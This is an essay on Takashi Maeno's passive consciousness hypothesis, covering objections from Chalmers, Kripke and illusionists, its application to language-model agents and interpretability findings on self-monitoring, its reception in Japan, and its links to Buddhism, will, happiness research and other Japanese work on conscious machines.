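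Another difficulty is that natural selection acts on behaviour. The two animals behave identically, so selection would not favour the one that humans find easier to understand. Maeno would do better to use his own principle that evolution produces useless extras when they accompany something useful, and to treat pain qualia as an extra that comes with the function. Even then, the argument would cover only animals, because he has explained why a robot might have the behaviour without the pain.

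### Replies to Chalmers and Kripke

Chalmers uses his zombie to argue against physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts. If a physical duplicate of a person could lack feeling, then feeling must be something beyond the physical. Maeno replies that this argument assumes its conclusion, because anyone who can imagine such a duplicate has already assumed that neural networks don't produce qualia. Chalmers can point to something physicalism hasn't explained, but in Maeno's view this can't show whether physicalism is false or merely incomplete.

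Maeno doesn't claim to have refuted the other side. He compares the choice between the two views to believing in God, or to preferring liberalism to communism, and describes his own physicalism as the ordinary, naive outlook of a scientist or engineer in modern Japan. As a physicalist, he asks how evolution, which only reworks old structures, could suddenly have produced something independent of matter, and how it would have benefited the animal. The phenomenologist Yoshiyuki Sato argues similarly in *意識の成立と構造* ("The Formation and Structure of Consciousness"), recommending that we ask what purpose consciousness arose to serve in living things instead of speculating about zombies.

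Chalmers would not accept that he has assumed his conclusion. He thinks the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction, and that a physicalist can check this too. Many physicalists agree, but deny that this makes zombies possible. They point out that people could once imagine water that wasn't H₂O, although water could never have been anything else. Maeno could give this reply, and it may be better than his own because it doesn't depend on what he can or can't imagine.

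Kripke's objection is harder for Maeno to answer. In Maeno's version, Kripke says that pain can't be the same thing as a pattern of firing neurons, because recreating the pattern in a dead person's brain would not produce pain. Maeno answers that the two are inseparable as long as consciousness is switched on. In his account, another neural network controls the switch, which is off in sleep or death.

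This deals with the corpse example, but Kripke's famous argument in *Naming and Necessity* doesn't depend on it. If pain and a brain state are the same thing, neither can exist without the other, yet it seems possible for that brain state to occur without pain. When it seems possible for water not to be H2O, one can explain the mistake by saying that people are imagining some other liquid that looks like water. That explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Maeno's switch only adds to the brain state, so Kripke could still ask whether the firing pattern and the switch together might occur without pain.

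### If pain is an illusion

The abstract's fourth claim, that qualia are illusions, might seem to remove the problem, since perhaps a robot needs only the illusion. Maeno supports the claim with examples of where people feel pain. When someone cuts a finger, receptors there send signals to the cortex, and the brain produces the pain. Yet the person feels it in the finger, which has nothing that can produce it. People who have lost an arm can feel their missing nails digging into their missing palm. Maeno concludes that the brain creates the illusion of such experiences, though he doesn't know how.

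These cases show that people can be wrong about where a pain is, but not that there is no pain. The amputee is mistaken about having a hand, but he wants treatment for something that hurts. Shibata, who shares Maeno's physicalism, objects bluntly that anyone told that pain is an "illusion" will want to groan that it hurts, and that theorists should start from that fact before they build the rest of their theory.

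Illusionists such as Frankish agree that the amputee is distressed, strongly wants it to stop and can't think about much else. But they think the brain misrepresents these states as having a special inner quality, much as a person may misjudge the length of a line. In their view, the misrepresentation need not itself be felt, so the objection that an illusion must be felt assumes what they dispute. Critics reply that there is no difference between how pain seems and how it is.

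If Maeno took the illusionist answer, building the function would be enough. The abstract would then be right, but he would have to withdraw his statement that the pain robot lacks something humans have. If the illusion is itself something felt, the robot does lack it, and calling it an illusion does not help engineers make it.

### Today's AI agents

Maeno wrote his criterion for robots with bodies, so applying it to today's AI agents extends his view. Such an agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file, and software carries it out. The action and its result go into a running record that the model reads before the next step. When the record grows too long, the model may replace it with a summary such as "I changed the settings, but the test still failed."

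The running record alone is no more than the phone log mentioned earlier. The summary is closer to Module A because it picks out what mattered and stores it in the first person for later use. On a generous reading, such an agent has a crude form of functional consciousness. This form is not very passive, since the agent reads the record at every step, not just when a similar situation next comes up.

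On a stricter reading, Module A has to monitor what the system's own processes have done, and a plausible first-person account isn't enough. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Its description turned parallel processing into a serial story, as Maeno says happens in people, but the model had probably learned the story from human explanations of arithmetic and not by observing itself.

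Later that year Lindsey tested more directly whether models can monitor themselves. He inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another test he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

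The second result closely resembles Maeno's "I decided". The model's claim to have intended the word depended partly on its own earlier states, so it was doing some monitoring. Lindsey could give it a false memory of an intention by changing those states. The monitoring seems patchy, given the 20% figure, but Maeno never says how reliable Module A has to be.

Other tests of consciousness require more than Maeno's. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories, and they developed the approach further in a 2025 article. Their indicators include broadcasting information to the whole system and having a model of one's own attention, but not episodic memory. An agent could therefore meet Maeno's criterion and do badly on theirs. In *Digital Intelligent Conscious Beings* (2025), the neuroinformatics researcher Włodzisław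 Duch starts from John Locke's definition of consciousness as the perception of what passes in one's own mind, and lists perception, introspection and self-reflection as the mechanisms it needs. A record of edited files shows an agent what it did, which is enough for Maeno. Locke's definition would also require access to what went on inside the model before it acted.

None of these tests shows that an agent feels anything, and an agent's own reports of its feelings are weaker evidence than Maeno's pain robot would suggest. That robot was hard to dismiss because it shared every function of human consciousness. A language model can describe an hour of agony in convincing detail because people have written such descriptions, even if it has no body and nothing has gone wrong inside it.

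## How the idea was received in Japan

Maeno wrote his 2004 book for general readers, partly to rebut the brain scientist Ken Mogi, who was telling the Japanese public about qualia and calling the mind the world's greatest mystery. In *私にとっての宗教* ("What Religion Means to Me"), a 2016 talk to a study group on science and religion, Maeno recalled feeling strongly that Mogi was wrong and that someone had to correct the public's view. He argued that the mind is an illusion, so there was no need to make such a fuss about it.

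He followed it with two more books for general readers in 2007. *錯覚する脳* ("The Brain That Deceives Itself") is subtitled "'Delicious' and 'painful' were illusions too". *脳の中の「私」はなぜ見つからないのか?* ("Why Can't We Find the 'I' in the Brain?") is a roboticist's history of ideas about brain and mind. The publisher Chikuma Shobō reissued the 2004 book as a pocket paperback in 2010.

Academics were interested too. Maeno's own list of publications and talks includes more than a dozen lectures on the mind between 2005 and 2007. He spoke to philosophy graduate students at Toyo University, a research group on systems with consciousness and emotion, and Keio's psychology alumni, as well as a coaching circle and an adult education class. *Gendai Shisō* printed his essay in a special issue on evolution in February 2006. A month later he gave an invited talk to the Japan Society for Working Memory on consciousness,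 episodic memory and working memory in humans and robots. He also contributed to *感情とクオリアの謎* ("The Riddle of Emotion and Qualia"), a 2008 volume with Shibata and another philosopher, Toshihiko Miura. Philosophers and psychologists were clearly willing to hear him out, but we can't judge from a list of invitations whether he convinced them.

### An argument about will

In June 2006 Keio's magazine *Mita Hyoron* published a round-table discussion between Maeno and three fellow robotics researchers, Hajime Asama, Yoji Yamada and the chairman, Kazuo Yoshida. They talked mostly about making robots safe and useful around people. The subject of will came up when Yamada explained how he understood the traditional Japanese division of the mind into intellect, feeling and will.

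For Yamada, intellect deals with information from the senses, and feeling comes from inner needs such as hunger. Together they produce many conflicting desires and aversions. Will is the mechanism that resolves these conflicts by using past experience to select the one action that seems best now, according to standards which that experience has strengthened.

Maeno gave his usual answer that will also arises from the unconscious and only feels like one's own decision. He called this view close to nihilism and took it to mean that humans are less grand than they think.

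Yamada and Maeno disagreed less than it seems. Yamada described how possible actions are weighed until one wins, but he never said that the weighing was conscious. Maeno was explaining why the winning action feels like one's own choice. Yamada's mechanism could also give Maeno's democracy of little people the rule it lacks for counting votes.

Later in the conversation they came close to such a rule. Maeno pointed out that the human brain has many inhibitory connections, and suggested that the more parts a system has, the more they need to inhibit one another. Yamada agreed and brought up the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Dopamine there can strengthen or lift the inhibition, so that only actions likely to bring a reward go ahead. Asama thought this explanation was incomplete, because the cortex also sends excitatory signals and movement depends on the balance between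 excitation and inhibition. He said that in Parkinson's disease, a lack of dopamine makes the inhibition too strong, and people have trouble walking.

They left open what kind of past experience the will draws on. Habits and learned rewards can operate without consciousness. But if the will also draws on episodic memories, consciousness influences it indirectly, as it did with the second cup of coffee.

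### No self and not self

Maeno says his theory had nothing to do with Buddhism at first. Michiko Ishitobi, a scholar of Buddhist logic, made the connection when she wrote that his view was the same as the Buddha's. Maeno then read the Buddhist scholars Hajime Nakamura and D. T. Suzuki and decided that she had a point.

Scholars disagree about whether the Buddha's teaching usually called "no self" meant that there is no "I" (無我) or that the things people take to be "I" are not "I" (非我, "not self"). Maeno accepts both readings. In his 2013 slides, he matches "no self" with the claim that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, like the water a driver seems to see on a hot road. He matches "not self" with the claim that functional consciousness follows the results of the little people, so something in the brain does decide, but it isn't the conscious "I".

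An experiment that Maeno described in the 2016 talk illustrates the second claim. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients after surgeons had disconnected the two halves of their brains. In Maeno's telling, the experimenter tells the right half to walk, and the patient walks. The experimenter then asks the left half why. It never received the instruction, but the patient answers that he is thirsty and is going to buy a juice. He sincerely claims as his own an action that another part of his brain began. This shows that people can invent a reason without knowing it, but not that they always do.

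Maeno's hypothesis only partly matches Buddhism. In one early discourse, the Buddha argues that body, feeling, perception, mental dispositions and consciousness are all not self, partly because nobody can order them to be different. Maeno likewise denies that consciousness is in control. But the Buddha's argument also applies to unconscious processes, so it gives no reason to think that they are in control instead. Denying that experience has a permanent owner also doesn't require calling the experience itself an illusion.

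Intention is a further difficulty, because early Buddhist texts identify karma with intention and tell people to train their attention. Masatoshi Ueki, a scholar of early Buddhism who spoke at the same 2016 meeting, stressed the Buddha's view that people become noble or base through how they live, whatever their birth. Maeno could reply that unconscious modules do the training and the living. That may be consistent, but it comes from his theory, not from the texts.

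Maeno went further and said that the Buddha, 2,500 years ago, had said things that agree with brain experiments, though he admitted that this might be a little rough. Another speaker, the religion scholar Akira Masaki, gave reasons for caution, though he didn't aim them at Maeno. He doubted the claim that Buddhism is admirable because it doesn't conflict with science. He also said that people who measure meditation by brain waves often end up practising to produce the right waves and forget about enlightenment. A reader who keeps only the parts of Buddhism that suit a theory of the brain could lose sight of enlightenment in a similar way.

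### Is this an Eastern idea?

At the round table, Maeno contrasted his theory with what he called the Western view, that people have free will and an established self that actively directs them. He thought that humans were ultimately the same as robots, and that this agreed with the Buddha and Taoism. Yoshida added that Western researchers had tried to build only the conscious part of the mind, and probably found the idea of a robot with an unconscious frightening. The 2013 slides draw a broader contrast, in which the modern West understands value by dividing things up and may be trapped in its own logic.

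The history of ideas doesn't support this contrast between Eastern and Western thought. In the eighteenth century, David Hume looked for his self and reported finding only perceptions. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *The Ego Tunnel* (2009) that there is no self, only a virtual one that the brain produces. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, the philosopher Jay Garfield draws on both Buddhism and Western philosophy to argue against the self. In India, the Buddha argued with neighbours who believed in an eternal self, and Hindu philosophers went on defending it for centuries. In his slides, Maeno sets aside Confucianism and Shinto before concluding that Eastern thought rests on nothingness.

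In the same conversation, Maeno mentioned a counterexample to Yoshida's claim about robotics. The subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks developed at MIT in the 1980s, controls robots through simple behaviours that run in parallel without a central planner.

Maeno partly conceded the point when he added that contemporary philosophy was also close to his view. But he also used the contrast in place of an argument in 2016, when he said that Libet had proposed a conscious veto because, as a Christian and an American, he couldn't believe that free will didn't exist. Libet came from a Jewish family, and his background has no bearing on whether people can veto a movement anyway. Maeno then gave a better objection, that nobody has observed such a veto coming from consciousness.

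Japanese people may still feel differently about robots than people elsewhere do. Yoshida mentioned the friendly robots of Japanese comics and the factories where every industrial robot had a name. Maeno quoted a German teacher at Keio who, after many years in Japan, still found it unsettling that Japanese people built humanoids at all. These are only anecdotes, and in a 2007 survey of several countries by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, the Japanese respondents were not especially positive about robots.

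### From nihilism to happiness

Maeno didn't find his own theory comforting. At the end of the 2006 essay, he concluded that if individuals are only vehicles for their genes, consciousness is a part in a disposable vehicle. He understood this as a theory, but wrote that he didn't want to die and asked whether there was a more reassuring conclusion. He then repeated an elderly woman's remark that wind and insects have no worries, and that people who lose their memories in old age are becoming happy in the same way.

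By 2013 he was drawing encouragement from the same premises, reasoning that everyone is going to die, so there is nothing to fear, and people are free to create something from nothing. He told Kobayashi that he had to go down to the root before he could get to virtue, and wondered how public philosophy could start there.

In 2008 Maeno moved from mechanical engineering to Keio's graduate school of system design and management and began to study happiness. He later explained that he had settled to his own satisfaction what the mind is, but had not asked how people should live if it is an illusion. He approached this question as an engineer, using statistics to find out what happy people have in common. He found that they have dreams or goals, feel grateful, look on the bright side and are true to themselves. He also wanted to know how to design cameras and robots that would make people happier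 the more they used them. Keio University's *Books* lists about 87 titles by Maeno, of which the 2004 book is the third oldest.

Advising people to be grateful may seem odd if consciousness doesn't control what they do, but Maeno can reply that their unconscious modules take in the advice and act on it. It is harder to explain why happiness would matter if the feeling of it is an illusion. Pain raises the same difficulty. If people really feel the illusion, the happiness is real enough to study and to want.

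### Criticism in print

Maeno said in 2016 that opinion was divided on whether consciousness exists only to supply episodic memory, but he didn't name his opponents. Sustained criticism of him by name seems scarce, although reviews in Japanese newspapers and society newsletters can be hard to trace. The sharpest objection is in a 2021 philosophy paper by Shibata, who complains about theorists who call pain an illusion. Yamada gives an alternative account of will in part of a conversation in a university magazine, and Ishitobi's comparison is friendly. No Japanese psychologist or neuroscientist has run a well-known experiment designed to test the passive consciousness hypothesis as a whole.

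How Maeno presented the idea may partly explain this reception. He argued for it mainly in popular books, with one paper for roboticists and one essay for a general intellectual magazine. A psychologist who wanted to challenge him had no experiment of his to repeat, and could criticise Libet without mentioning Maeno.

### Three other routes to a conscious machine

Other researchers in Japan have also tried to explain consciousness by building machines, and they generally give it more to do.

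Junichi Takeno of Meiji University defines consciousness as consistency between cognition and behaviour. His basic unit is a neural network that uses the same internal representation to recognise a movement and to produce one. In experiments from 2005 onwards, he put a small wheeled robot in front of a mirror. It compared its own movements with those it saw, and could distinguish its reflection from an identical robot that was imitating it, because the reflection matched more closely. The shared representation helps to produce the next movement, so in Takeno's design consciousness is part of the control loop. But a robot can measure how well two movements match without feeling anything or remembering that it has met the mirror before, and Maeno would say that Takeno's robot lacks Module A.

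Jun Tani, now at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, trains robots with neural networks that predict what they will sense as they act. In a 2008 experiment, he and Yuichi Yamashita taught a humanoid robot to handle an object. The fast-changing units in its network came to represent single movements, and the slow-changing units came to represent their order in the task, although nobody had programmed this division. In *Exploring Robotic Minds* (2016), Tani connects consciousness with moments when the robot's intention conflicts with what it senses and the network has to revise the intention. A person would reach smoothly for a cup without being conscious of it, but would become aware of the reach if someone moved the cup. Tani agrees with Maeno that an intention can begin unconsciously, but in his account awareness belongs to a process that changes the action while it is under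 way.

Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo hold the view furthest from Maeno's. Their Dual-Laws Model, a theory published in 2026, describes a system with two levels, each with its own laws, in which the higher level influences the lower one through feedback. They expect a conscious system of this kind to form its own goals and to think about things that its immediate surroundings have not prompted. Maeno's robot goes to the charger because its modules have already determined that it will, whereas their system could adopt a goal at the higher level and adjust the lower level to match. To support this, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi have to show that the higher level has effects that a complete account of the lower level would not explain.
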